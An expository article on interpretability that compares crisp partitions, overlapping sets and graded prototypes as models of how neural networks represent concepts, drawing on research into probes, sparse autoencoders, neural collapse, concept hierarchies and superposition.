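# Crisp partitions, overlapping sets and graded prototypes as models of concepts in neural networks

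## Categories, activations and the three models

An artificial neural network turns each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a list of numbers and computes its output from them. Researchers who study the inside of these networks search the numbers for concepts such as "bird" or "honest". A category is a grouping of things, such as birds, and its extension is the set of its members. A concept is whatever in a mind or a network picks out the category.

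Three accounts of categories have simple mathematical forms. The first treats categories as a partition, in which every item belongs to exactly one category. The second treats them as overlapping sets, so an item can belong to several. The third builds each category around a prototype, a central point that members can be closer to or farther from.

Anyone who claims to have found, changed or checked a concept in a network relies on some such account, usually without stating it. In *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) observe that studies have made different and often implicit assumptions about what it means for a network to represent a concept. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) write that the literature has no precise definition of "concept".

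The choice among the three models affects how a developer would correct a network that treats flattery as honest. If "honest" is one class in a partition, the developer moves a boundary, and whatever leaves "honest" must land in a neighbouring class. If it is one of many overlapping sets, the developer can remove flattery from it and leave flattery in the other sets it belongs to, such as "polite". If it is closeness to a prototype, the developer has to shift the prototype or change how fast membership falls off around it, and either change also alters the degree of membership of cases unrelated to flattery.

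### Reading and changing activations

A network consists of layers, each of which computes new numbers from those of the previous layer. An activation is the vector of numbers that a layer produces for one input or, in a language model, for one token (a word or piece of a word). All the vectors that a layer can produce make up its activation space. Zhang and colleagues used the image network DINOv3 in their experiments. It represents each picture with 768 numbers, so each picture is a point in a 768-dimensional space, where distance and direction have their ordinary geometric meaning.

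The simplest tool for reading such a space is the linear probe, a linear classifier trained to predict a property from activations. Researchers gather labelled inputs, record the activation $x$ for each one at a chosen layer, and fit a vector of weights $w$ and a number $b$ so that $w \cdot x + b$ is positive for birds and negative for everything else. Training the probe does not change the network; *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) compares probes to thermometers in the hidden layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that early probing studies tested whether a layer's activations carried information such as syntactic categories or sentence length.

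Whether a probe succeeds can depend on how the researcher draws the categories. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Nanda and colleagues on a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes that sorted the stones into black and white were right only 62 to 75 percent of the time, while probes that sorted them into "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, were right 99 percent of the time. A researcher who had tried only black and white might have concluded that the network had no linear record of the board.

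Steering means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs. Researchers usually replace the activation $x$ with $x + \alpha v$, where $v$ is a vector that stands for a concept and $\alpha$ sets the strength. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), from the AI company Anthropic, combines reading and steering. The researchers had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. To get the vector for each emotion, they averaged the activations over its stories, subtracted the average over all emotions, and removed some directions that also varied in neutral text.

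They then asked the model to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, the rating used in chess. Activities that strongly activated the "blissful" vector tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71). Adding that vector to the activations for half of the activities raised their scores by 212 points on average, while adding the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303.

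The correlation and the steering result support different claims. Lee and colleagues distinguish between whether a network forms a representation, which a probe can test, and whether the rest of the network uses it, which requires an intervention to test. A probe may well detect information that no later layer uses. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) expand this distinction into six levels of evidence. At the lowest level, some decoder predicts the property better with the activation than without it. At the fifth, an intervention changes behaviour through the claimed pathway. The sixth requires an account that correctly predicts results it was not fitted to. Much of the evidence about the shape of concepts comes from probes, so it falls at the lower end of this scale.

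### Sparse autoencoders

A probe needs a category that someone has named in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned list, and researchers hope that each vector on the list will match a feature, that is, a property that the network itself represents. The list can be longer than the layer has dimensions because networks appear to pack in more features than they have dimensions, an arrangement known as superposition. In its standard form the SAE has an encoder and a decoder:

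$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is the activation, with $n$ numbers, and $z$ holds the values of $m$ latents, the units of the SAE, with $m$ usually larger than $n$. The function ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one vector on the list, so the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is a sum of these vectors, each multiplied by the value of its latent, plus a fixed offset. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make the following quantity small:

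$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by $\lambda$. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that an SAE needs both because without the first, the encoder could produce sparse codes that no longer preserved the activation, and without the second, it could use many small values on every example.

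A two-dimensional example shows the effect of the penalty. Let the activation be (4,1), and let the list contain three vectors of length one: one along each axis, and one that points towards (4,1). The SAE can rebuild the activation from the two axis vectors, with latent values 4 and 1, which sum to 5. It can also use the third vector alone, with a value of about 4.1. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second has a smaller penalty, so training favours it, and a single latent comes to stand for that direction. The vectors need fixed lengths because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking every latent and lengthening its vector to compensate. Some SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest latents for each input, setting the rest to zero.

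Researchers have to interpret a latent themselves, because this procedure does not give it a meaning. They look at the inputs that activate the latent most strongly and describe what those inputs have in common. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the interpretation of a latent rests in practice on a set of examples, even if talk of directions suggests otherwise.

### The three models as functions

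Each account of categories becomes a function on activation space. Write $A$ for the space and number the categories from 1 to $K$.

A partition is a function $f: A \to \{1, \dots, K\}$ that gives each point exactly one label, so its regions cover $A$ without overlapping. Multiclass probes build in this exclusivity. Naowarat and colleagues define a concept as the set of possible outcomes of a random variable, such as profession, and each short biography in their data has one of 28 professions. Their classifier computes $p(y \mid x) \propto \exp(Wx + b)$, with probabilities that sum to one across the labels, and choosing the most probable label for each point yields a partition. Labels exclude one another only within a single variable. Each biography also has a gender label, which comes from a second partition of the same space whose regions overlap those of the first.

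In the overlapping-sets model, the function is $S: A \to \mathcal{P}(\{1, \dots, K\})$, where $\mathcal{P}$ denotes the set of all subsets. Each point receives a set of labels, which may contain several labels or none. Equivalently, each point is given a yes-or-no answer for each of the $K$ labels. Zhang and colleagues set up their theory this way, treating both a human concept and the region where a latent is active as sets of points. An input normally activates more than one latent. A ReLU latent is active everywhere on one side of a flat boundary.

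A prototype model assigns to each category $k$ a centre $p_k$ and to each point a degree of membership between 0 and 1:

$$\mu_k(x) = g(\lVert x - p_k \rVert)$$

The function $g$ equals 1 at distance zero and falls as the distance grows. The degrees for different categories need not add up to one. In mathematics, a set with degrees of membership is called a fuzzy set, an idea that Cintula, Fermüller and Noguera, in *Fuzzy Logic*, trace to a 1965 paper by Lotfi Zadeh. *A Label Semantics Approach to Linguistic Hedges* (2016) links fuzzy sets to psychology in nearly these terms, with membership depending on similarity to a prototype in a space with distances. The emotion vectors of Sofroniew and colleagues resemble prototypes in one respect, since each comes from an average over examples. However, the reading from an emotion vector measures how far an activation extends along it, so the reading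 has no maximum at a centre.

One model can be converted into another. A partition is a family of sets that do not overlap. Applying a threshold to each degree of membership turns prototypes into sets, and assigning every point to its nearest prototype gives a partition. With two prototypes, a linear classifier could draw the same partition. A table of correct labels is therefore seldom enough to determine which model fits.

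### A robin, a penguin and a bat

In an invented example, a layer produces only two numbers, neither of which has a meaning of its own. The activation is (4,1) for a robin, (3,2) for a penguin and (2,3) for a bat. The bird prototype is at (4,1), the same point as the robin, and the mammal prototype is at (1,4).

| Animal | Partition | Overlapping sets | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin (4,1) | bird | bird, winged animal | fully a bird; a mammal to a very low degree |
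| Penguin (3,2) | bird | bird, winged animal | a bird to a lower degree than the robin; less a mammal than a bird |
| Bat (2,3) | mammal | mammal, winged animal | more a mammal than a bird; less a bird than the penguin |

The partition labels the robin and the penguin "bird" and the bat "mammal". It treats the robin and the penguin as equally birds, and it doesn't record the bat's resemblance to either. The overlapping sets record part of that resemblance, because the bat is in "winged animal" with the two birds but not in "bird". However, these sets still treat the robin and the penguin alike.

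Only the prototype model distinguishes the robin from the penguin. But it also makes a bat a bird to some small degree, which no zoologist would accept, so a defender of the model has to add a threshold or interpret that degree as something other than membership.

In this layout, the penguin sits exactly halfway between the robin and the bat, so a set of flying animals would have to include both ends of a line but exclude the middle. The overlapping-sets model permits this because it puts no condition on the shape of a set. A single ReLU latent cannot pick out such a set, because any flat boundary with the robin and the bat on one side has the penguin on that side too. A third number in the activation could remove the difficulty, and activations in real layers have hundreds or thousands of numbers.

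### Membership, typicality and confidence

In the prototype model a penguin is "less of a bird", which sounds odd because the phrase could refer to degree of membership, typicality or confidence. Degree of membership is the extent to which an item belongs to a category. Typicality is how good an example of the category people judge it to be. Confidence is how certain a person's judgment or a classifier's output is.

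Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, discusses Osherson and Smith's argument that membership and typicality must be different functions, because robins and penguins are both fully birds but robins are more typical. Even numbers are a clearer example. Kalish (1992), in *A Re-examination of Graded Membership in Animal and Artifact Categories*, points out that 34 is a less typical even number than 2 but just as even.

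People do not always keep membership and typicality apart. Kalish asked 19 students to rate both, with a separate box for "don't know". When the students rated whether a penguin is a bird, 40 percent of their membership ratings fell between the two extremes, compared with fewer than 10 percent for a hummingbird. Kalish acknowledged that typicality might have influenced the answers. In a larger study with 293 items, *Domain differences in absolute judgments of category membership*, Diesendruck and Gelman (1999) found that adults treated membership as more all-or-none than typicality for animals, but not for artifacts.

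Hampton accepts that typicality and membership are different functions but denies that they need different sources. In his threshold model, both depend on similarity to the prototype. As similarity rises, typicality keeps rising, while membership stays near zero, climbs through a borderline region and then levels off at one. Robins and penguins are both similar enough to the prototype to count fully as birds, but robins are more typical. Graded closeness in a network's activations is therefore weak evidence against crisp categories, because the gradient could reflect typicality, with a sharp boundary somewhere along it.

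Confidence is easy to confuse with degree of membership, because both run from 0 to 1. But being 60 percent sure that an animal seen at dusk is a bat does not make its degree of membership in the category 0.6. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Fuzzy Logic* give a formal reason for keeping the two apart. In fuzzy logic, the degree of truth of "P and Q" depends only on the degrees of P and of Q. The probability of sun at noon and rain at midnight, however, also depends on how the two events are connected.

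A linear probe's score of 0.6 for "bird" is therefore an estimate of how likely that label is to be right. The score rises with distance from the probe's boundary, regardless of closeness to any centre. A language model's certainty can't stand in for typicality either. *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models* (2023) compared two kinds of language model on typicality data that the psychologist Eleanor Rosch had collected from people. Models that fill in missing words grew less certain as items became less typical, while models that predict the next word grew more certain.

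## The case for crisp partitions

The classical theory, the oldest account of concepts, equates a concept with a definition, which lists conditions that every member must meet and that together guarantee membership. For example, a bachelor is an unmarried man, so anyone who meets both conditions is a bachelor, anyone who fails either is not, and no bachelor is more of a bachelor than another. The logician Gottlob Frege held that a proper concept must determine, for every object, whether it falls under the concept.

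The theory works best where people reason from membership. For example, the proof that $n(n+1)$ is even for every whole number $n$ has two cases. If $n$ is even, the product has an even factor, and if $n$ is odd, $n+1$ is that factor. The proof covers every whole number only because each one is either even or odd. Courts often need sharp categories too, as when a judge has to rule whether a defendant was eighteen on the day of the offence. The definitions of kinship terms also cover cases that resemblance would miss. A six-year-old girl whose grown-up sister has a baby is an aunt, even though she doesn't resemble a typical one.

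Defenders of the theory can accept that people rate some members of a category as better examples than others, because they separate the definition from the rough cues people use to recognise members quickly. Grey hair helps people spot a grandmother, but she is one because she has a grandchild. On this view, typicality ratings reflect the cues and do not count against the definition.

The theory gives the partition model only limited support. Its defenders have found few satisfactory definitions for everyday words such as "game". Also, a single definition only separates members from non-members. It does not establish that several categories exclude one another, which holds only when the categories are values of a single variable, such as mammal, bird and fish.

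### Flat-sided regions in ReLU networks

Networks built from ReLU units necessarily partition their input space, because each unit applies ReLU to a weighted sum of its inputs and is therefore either on, with a positive output, or off. For example, a network with one input number $x$ and the output $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ has two units, which divide the number line into three pieces with a different linear function on each. Below 0, both units are off and the output is 0. Between 0 and 1, only the first unit is on and the output is $x$. Above 1, both are on and the output is $2 - x$.

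With more input numbers, the pieces become convex polytopes, which are regions with flat sides and no dents. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) proves that all the inputs with the same on-off pattern form one such polytope. Every input has exactly one pattern, so the polytopes form a partition in the strict sense. A network with $N$ ReLU units has at most $2^N$ of them, and inside each one the network reduces to a single linear map plus a constant.

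Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, proposed describing networks in terms of these regions, or polytopes. One reason was that an activation's direction alone does not determine what it represents. When they scaled up a hidden activation for a picture of a cougar without changing its direction, the network relabelled the picture a cheetah. They gave each polytope a "spline code", a string of ones and zeros that records which units in the following layers are on. Polytopes that share a boundary have codes that differ in one digit, and they usually apply similar maps, so the paper's authors proposed treating a concept as a group of neighbouring polytopes.

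They tested the idea on the image classifier InceptionV1 and the language model GPT2-small. Most clusters of activations had a single recognisable meaning, such as a kind of animal, strings of DNA or an emotional state. Clustering the spline codes also produced meaningful groups, even though the codes keep only ones and zeros. However, most directions they extracted from the same models by a standard method also had a single meaning, so this result doesn't favour regions over directions.

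In a second test, the researchers counted the polytope boundaries per unit of distance between pairs of images in InceptionV1. They found more boundaries between images from different classes than between images from the same class. The difference was small but grew in later layers, and an untrained network did not show it. A third prediction, that the network's label would change where boundaries are dense, held only in part, because many labels changed far from the origin, where boundaries are sparse.

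Training places somewhat more boundaries between classes. But a network has far more polytopes than a person has concepts, and the mathematics doesn't determine which ones to group together. Black and colleagues wrote that they were not sure whether the benefits of the approach outweighed its drawbacks.

Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, start from the same partition but look for features in the linear maps attached to the regions. They summarise each map by one vector, which they call its centroid. Let $J$ be the matrix that records how much each output changes per unit of each input. The centroid adds up, for each input, its effects on all the outputs:

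$$\mu = J^{\top}\mathbf{1}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. If a region sends $(x_1, x_2)$ to $(2x_1 + x_2,\ x_1 - x_2)$, its centroid is $(3, 0)$. Despite the name, a centroid need not lie inside its region.

The hypothesis is that features are directions in the space of centroids, so inputs share a feature when the network treats them similarly. In one experiment, a network learned to tell the inside of a star from the outside, and the centroids for points along the star's edges separated along straight lines. In another, the researchers coloured pictures of clothing so that colour matched the type of garment to varying degrees. They report that probes on centroids were less prone than probes on activations to pick out colour when the network did not use it.

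This is mixed support for crisp partitions. The regions are exact in a ReLU network but only approximate in networks with smooth units, which include many language models. The features are directions, and an input can lie more or less far along a direction. A network can therefore partition its inputs strictly even though the concepts researchers read from it are graded.

### Neural collapse

Classifiers provide a better argument, because training can erase the differences within a class. This phenomenon, called neural collapse, appears when researchers keep training a classifier after it has stopped making errors on its training data. Papyan and two colleagues first described it in 2020, and *Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) also sets it out.

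In the last layer before the output, the activations for each class converge until they nearly coincide with the class mean. The means spread out around their common centre, at equal distances from it and at equal angles to one another. With $C$ classes, the cosine of the angle between any two means approaches $-1/(C-1)$. Three means form an equilateral triangle, with angles of 120 degrees at the centre, and four form a regular tetrahedron. The classifier's weight vector for each class also aligns with that class's mean, so the classifier gives each input the label of the nearest mean.

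If a network collapsed fully on the class "bird", a robin and a penguin from its training data would have the same activation in this layer, so nothing there would mark the robin as more typical. The partition model predicts this. The prototype model can also describe this result, with the class means as prototypes, but its degrees of membership would no longer distinguish one bird in the training data from another.

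Researchers impose the partition in these experiments, since every training image carries one label from an exclusive list. Collapse therefore proves that a network can form crisp classes when its task consists of them. Language models are a harder test. They too learn by classification, with the next token as the class, but Wu and Papyan point out that they break all four of the usual conditions for collapse:

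- The number of classes should not exceed the number of dimensions plus one. The researchers' training data, a set of simple children's stories called TinyStories, had 29,233 token classes, and their widest model had 1,024 dimensions.
- The classes should be equally common, but some tokens are far more frequent than others.
- Similar inputs should have the same label. Over half of the sequences begin "Once upon a time", and only three-quarters of those continue with a comma.
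- Training should continue past zero error. Language models rarely see their data more than a few times.

"Linguistic Collapse" reports that language models of 3.4 million to 205 million parameters moved towards collapse but did not reach it. In larger models with more training, variation within a class shrank relative to the distance between classes, the means spread more evenly, and the output agreed more often with the nearest-mean rule. The weight vectors did not align with the means. More collapsed models also predicted held-out text better, and some of that association remained among 21 models that differed only in the random order of their training data.

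In *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, Abrahao (2026) argues that language models cannot complete neural collapse. Abrahao divided the variance of activations in a layer near the output of 14 models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, into three parts: differences between broad categories of next token, differences between tokens within a category, and variation among contexts that precede the same token. The categories came from a clustering algorithm or from parts of speech. They accounted for only 4 to 12 percent of the variance, and context for 79 to 91 percent, apart from one model with degenerate activations. The shares showed no consistent trend with model size.

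The explanation is that a language model needs the variation. Suppose "he" and "she" make up a category. If every context that calls for one of them produced the same activation, the model would give the same odds of "he" against "she" in every sentence. For a category of two tokens, Abrahao proves a minimum for the spread $D$, the average squared distance of activations from their mean:

$$D \geq \frac{16\,\bar q\,(1-\bar q)}{R^2}\, I$$

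Here $\bar q$ is the average probability of the first token given the category, $I$ is the information the context gives about which of the two tokens to choose, and $R$ is an upper limit on the length of the difference between their output vectors. If the context affects the choice, $I$ and the spread are both above zero. The bound is still a conjecture for categories with more than two tokens.

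The two studies may disagree about the effect of size partly because they measure variation differently. Wu and Papyan's measure divides by an extra power of the distance between means. Abrahao found that a measure of this kind had produced a spurious scaling trend in an earlier version of the 2026 paper. That version had also used the average cosine between means as evidence that they were evenly spread. Abrahao now shows that once the overall mean is subtracted, any $K$ vectors of equal length have an average cosine of exactly $-1/(K-1)$, whether or not a network has learned anything.

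Category structure does not grow steadily during training. In the Pythia models, the share of variance between categories peaked at 15 to 21 percent within the first thousand steps, fell to 5 to 7 percent, and then partly recovered in four of six model sizes. A language model can still have crisp categories, because a sharp boundary can run between two widely scattered groups. But points on the same side of that boundary still differ in ways that a pure partition would discard.

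### Simplices and hierarchies

Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, derive something close to the classical theory from a requirement on steering. They study the last step of a language model, where the model compares the final activation with an output vector for each token and turns the resulting scores into probabilities. Adding a vector $v_{\text{animal}}$ that represents "animal" to the activation should make animal words more likely. It should not change the odds between "dog" and "cat", because then the vector would also represent some other concept.

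This requirement implies that every animal word has the same dot product with $v_{\text{animal}}$. With a suitable choice of origin, every other word has a dot product of zero. Membership in a perfect representation is therefore all-or-nothing, and "cat" is, in the paper's words, "exactly as much animal" as "dog". The researchers expect training to achieve this only approximately, with values scattered a little around the two levels.

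A set of alternatives such as {mammal, bird, fish} then corresponds to the convex hull of its members' vectors, the smallest region that contains them and every straight segment between them. If the model can give the alternatives any probabilities it likes, the hull is a simplex: a triangle for three alternatives, a tetrahedron for four. Subcategories obey a further rule:

$$v_{\text{animal}} \cdot (v_{\text{mammal}} - v_{\text{animal}}) = 0$$

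The step from "animal" to "mammal" is perpendicular to the animal vector. For example, if "animal" is (2,0,0), then "mammal" could be (2,1,0) and "bird" (2,0,1). Both have the same component in the animal direction and differ only in the other two. The rule applies the all-or-nothing idea to whole subcategories, so mammals are animals to the same extent as animals in general.

To test this, the researchers used WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of meanings. They kept the 957 concepts (593 for nouns and 364 for verbs) that had at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Google's Gemma-2B, and repeated the noun analysis on Meta's LLaMA-3-8B. They first "whitened" the output vectors, rescaling them so that their variance was equal in all directions, and then estimated each concept's vector from 70 percent of its words.

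On a scale where members should score 1 and other words 0, the held-out 30 percent of members scored close to 1 on average and random words close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the output vectors among the words, the held-out words' scores fell to about 0. Adding the difference between the animal and plant vectors to steer the model shifted the log-odds between animal and plant words by 5.1 on average, but those between reptile and mammal words by only 0.06. The differences between child and parent concepts were also nearly perpendicular to the parent vectors.

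Golechha and Nandi objected that random concepts show the same pattern. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a version of the criticism presented at the ICLR conference, calls the results "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces". The cosine between two random directions in $n$ dimensions averages zero, with a typical deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is about 0.02 for Gemma's 2,048 dimensions. Whitening pushes vectors further towards right angles. Simplices also arise easily, because any three points form a triangle unless they lie on one line. Golechha and Nandi found the same geometry for categories of unrelated words and for untrained output vectors. They also found that "joy" and "sadness" were perpendicular, though one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

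In the 2025 version of their paper, Park and colleagues respond with controls. When they replaced each concept's true parent with a random one, the cosine moved far from zero. Shuffled output vectors still gave right angles, because the words for "mammal" are a subset of the words for "animal", and this inclusion alone produces the effect. They therefore estimated each concept from its own independent sample of 70 percent of its words, which breaks the inclusion. With this change, only the real vectors still gave right angles.

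In their 2026 survey, Lee and colleagues are unconvinced by the random-parent control. If $r$ is the vector of a random parent, then $(v_{\text{mammal}} - r)\cdot r$ equals $v_{\text{mammal}}\cdot r - \|r\|^2$. The first term is close to zero in high dimensions, so the result is close to $-\|r\|^2$, which is nonzero. The control would therefore give a nonzero result whatever the model had learned.

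This argument does not apply to the 70 percent control or to the finding that held-out words score like the words used for estimation. Those two results are good evidence that the output vectors of category members share a component. The simplices are not evidence of anything comparable, because random points also form simplices and the controls concern only the right angles.

Even the right angles may have a graded origin. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, note that words closer together in WordNet appear near each other in text more often. They built artificial word vectors from a single formula in which this tendency decays exponentially with distance in the hierarchy. The vectors reproduced Park and colleagues' right angles approximately but never exactly. The model also predicts that the main directions of variation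 separate broad groups, such as plants and animals, before finer ones, such as birds and fish. Nava and Wyart found this order in simple word embeddings and in Gemma-2B, well above shuffled baselines. They conclude that the hierarchy is real but needs no special mechanism. This is awkward for the partition model, because a smooth decline in association is enough to produce what looks like all-or-nothing membership.

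The theory also covers only a model's last layer, as Lee and colleagues note, and its concepts consist of single-token words. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) extends the study of hierarchy to multi-token names, such as Babe Ruth as a baseball player, using maps from a child concept at an earlier layer to its parent at a later one.

### Methods that assume discrete codes

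Some researchers build the partition into their tools. The simplest of these tools is a clustering algorithm that assigns each activation to one group. The groups match human categories only partly. Abrahao's clusters, for example, aligned loosely with parts of speech. Vector quantisation also replaces each activation with the nearest vector in a learned list, called a codebook. Unlike an SAE, it represents each activation with only one vector.

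*Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for preferring a codebook: SAEs split concepts across many latents, and people reason in discrete categories. The method replaces each activation from a lower layer with a codebook entry and trains a decoder to reconstruct the activations of a higher layer. During training it picks randomly among the five nearest entries, favoring closer ones, so that more of the codebook gets used. Each entry is a prototype, since it is a running average of the activations assigned to it, but the entries partition the activations when the codebook is used because each activation is replaced with a single entry.

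To test whether the codes mattered, the researchers found the word that contributed most to a model's prediction, looked up its code, and removed that direction from the activation that represents the whole sentence. They then measured how well a probe could still classify the sentence. For the language model RoBERTa on film reviews, accuracy fell by 93 percent, to about 0.06, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing between positive and negative. Removing the direction must therefore have reversed most of the probe's answers, which is more than erasing information would do.

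The effects were much weaker on a larger model, LLaMA-2-7B. Its accuracy fell by 13 percent on film reviews, 6 percent on toxic comments and 2 percent on news topics, and plain clustering did slightly better on all three. The SAEs had almost no effect on that model, but on BERT, a model similar to RoBERTa, they beat the codebook on two of the three tasks. Still, annotators who saw word clouds of the codes guessed the model's predictions correctly 78 percent of the time, against 54 percent for clustering.

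Garg and colleagues also give the decoder the lower-layer activations, so the codebook doesn't have to encode low-level detail. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that the codes contain all the information needed to reconstruct the higher layer. The codes also don't show whether the network itself has discrete concepts, because a codebook would divide even a smooth cloud of points into separate cells.

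## The case for overlapping sets

A codebook gives each activation a single entry, but a robin is a bird, a flying animal and a garden visitor all at once. Two psychological models from the 1970s explain similarity through such multiple memberships. In the contrast model, which Amos Tversky published in 1977, every object has a set of features. Shared features make two objects more similar, and features that only one of them has make them less so:

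$$s(a,b) = \theta f(A \cap B) - \alpha f(A \setminus B) - \beta f(B \setminus A)$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the feature sets of objects $a$ and $b$, $f$ measures the weight of a set of features, and $\theta$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ control how much the shared and the distinctive features count.

Tversky argued against treating similarity as closeness in a space. Distance is the same in both directions, but people rated North Korea as more similar to China than China to North Korea. The formula allows this if $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, because the distinctive features of the first country then count for more, and people could think of fewer of those for North Korea. Suppose the shared features have a weight of 5, North Korea's own features 2 and China's 6, with $\theta = 1$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.25$. North Korea's similarity to China is 5 − 1 − 1.5 = 2.5, while China's similarity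 to North Korea is 5 − 3 − 0.5 = 1.5. Tversky also noted that Jamaica resembled Cuba in location and Cuba resembled the Soviet Union in politics, yet Jamaica and the Soviet Union had little in common. Features allow this because the two resemblances can rest on different ones, whereas two short distances can't add up to a very long one.

Roger Shepard and Phipps Arabie's additive clustering, from 1979, keeps only the shared features and treats each one as a cluster of objects:

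$$s_{ij} = \sum_k w_k\, p_{ik}\, p_{jk}$$

The number $p_{ik}$ is 1 if object $i$ belongs to cluster $k$ and 0 otherwise. Every cluster that contains both objects in a pair adds its weight $w_k$ to their similarity, and clusters can overlap freely. When Shepard and Arabie applied the method to judgments about the numbers 0 to 9, the clusters included powers of two (2, 4, 8), multiples of three (3, 6, 9) and large numbers (6 to 9). So 8 resembles 4 for one reason and 9 for another, which no single partition of the digits can express. A good fit is weak evidence unless there are few clusters, because ten digits form only 45 pairs, and 45 clusters of two digits each would reproduce any table of similarities.

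If a network's activation is a sum of perpendicular vectors, one for each cluster the input belongs to, then the dot product of two activations is exactly Shepard and Arabie's sum, with each cluster weighted by the squared length of its vector. With squared lengths of 3 for "bird", 2 for "flies" and 1 for "winged", the robin's dot product is 4 with the penguin and 3 with the bat, and the penguin's dot product with the bat is 1. The dot product matches only the shared part of Tversky's formula, since it is the same in both directions.

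### Superposition and its cost

A layer with 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions, and text has far more than 1,000 properties worth recording. Superposition gets around this limit with directions that are not quite perpendicular, at the price of interference. If every feature $i$ has a direction $v_i$ of length one and a value $z_i$, reading the activation $x$ along $v_i$ gives

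$$v_i \cdot x = z_i + \sum_{j \neq i} z_j\,(v_i \cdot v_j)$$

The sum is the interference from other features. It stays small if the features are sparse, because then most of the values $z_j$ are zero on any one input.

Shi and colleagues consider an extreme case in which one dimension stores two features. Suppose "mentions a bird" adds 1 to the activation $x$ and "contains Python code" subtracts 1. A network can read the first feature as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and the second as $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. Both readings are correct unless an input has both features, which then cancel and seem absent. If each feature occurs independently in 1 percent of inputs, this happens once in 10,000 inputs, and each reading accounts for about 99 percent of the variance in its feature. Dropping one feature to store the other perfectly would cause an error once in 100 inputs. A linear reading of $x$ never accounts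 for more than half of the variance, however rare the features are. A linear probe can therefore do badly on a feature that the layer stores well.

If a network represents three features as directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, a ReLU can exactly recover any one that occurs alone. But when all three are equally active, they cancel and give the same activation as an input with none of them, so no decoder, linear or not, can tell the two inputs apart. This is awkward for the overlapping-sets model, which is most useful when features occur together, because superposition causes the least interference when they rarely do.

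The idea became popular through *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), in which Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. As the features became sparser, the networks stored more of them, switching abruptly between arrangements. Features of equal importance settled into pentagons, tetrahedra and other regular shapes. The researchers wrote that some of this seemed "too elegant to be true" and was probably partly specific to their toy networks. Their caution was reasonable because, according to Shi and colleagues, a different training objective produces one large block of overlapping directions instead, and correlated features form clusters and rings.

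A neuron that responds to unrelated features does not by itself establish superposition in a real network. If two features each align with one neuron, rotating both by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, but the features stay perpendicular and do not interfere with each other. Training can also leave several features on one neuron even when the layer has enough dimensions to give each feature its own.

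Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, tested more directly whether activations are sums of a few vectors. They developed a score that estimates how many features are active at once, and on artificial data it was accurate up to about 20 active features. The token vectors of small BERT, TinyStories and GPT-2 models scored much lower than random Gaussian vectors, as expected if few features were active. The activations in every layer of four BERT models did too, and the first and last layers were the sparsest. This is decent evidence for sparse sums, but the method works less well when features greatly outnumber dimensions, because their sums then start to look Gaussian. The vectors also enter each sum in varying amounts, so the result fits graded features as well as sets.

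### How many features a layer can hold

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that researchers often run together. Linear representation means that the activation is a weighted sum of vectors, one per feature:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i\, a_i$$

Linear accessibility means that each feature also has a probe vector $b_i$ whose dot product with $x$ comes within some error $\varepsilon$ of $z_i$. Suppose there are $m$ features, with values between −1 and 1, and at most $k$ of them are active at once. Up to constants that depend on $\varepsilon$, the smallest number of dimensions $n$ that allows both then satisfies

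$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{m}{k} \;\lesssim\; n \;\lesssim\; k^2 \log m$$

The upper bound comes from filling each vector $a_i$ with random entries of $\pm 1/\sqrt{n}$ and using the same vector as the probe. With enough dimensions, every pair of vectors has a dot product smaller than $\varepsilon/k$, so $k$ active features together produce interference below $\varepsilon$. The proof needs about $4k^2 \ln m / \varepsilon^2$ dimensions. For a million features, ten of them active and an error below 0.5, that is about 22,100 dimensions. A trillion features need only twice as many, about 44,200, but doubling the active features to 20 among the original million quadruples the requirement to about 88,400.

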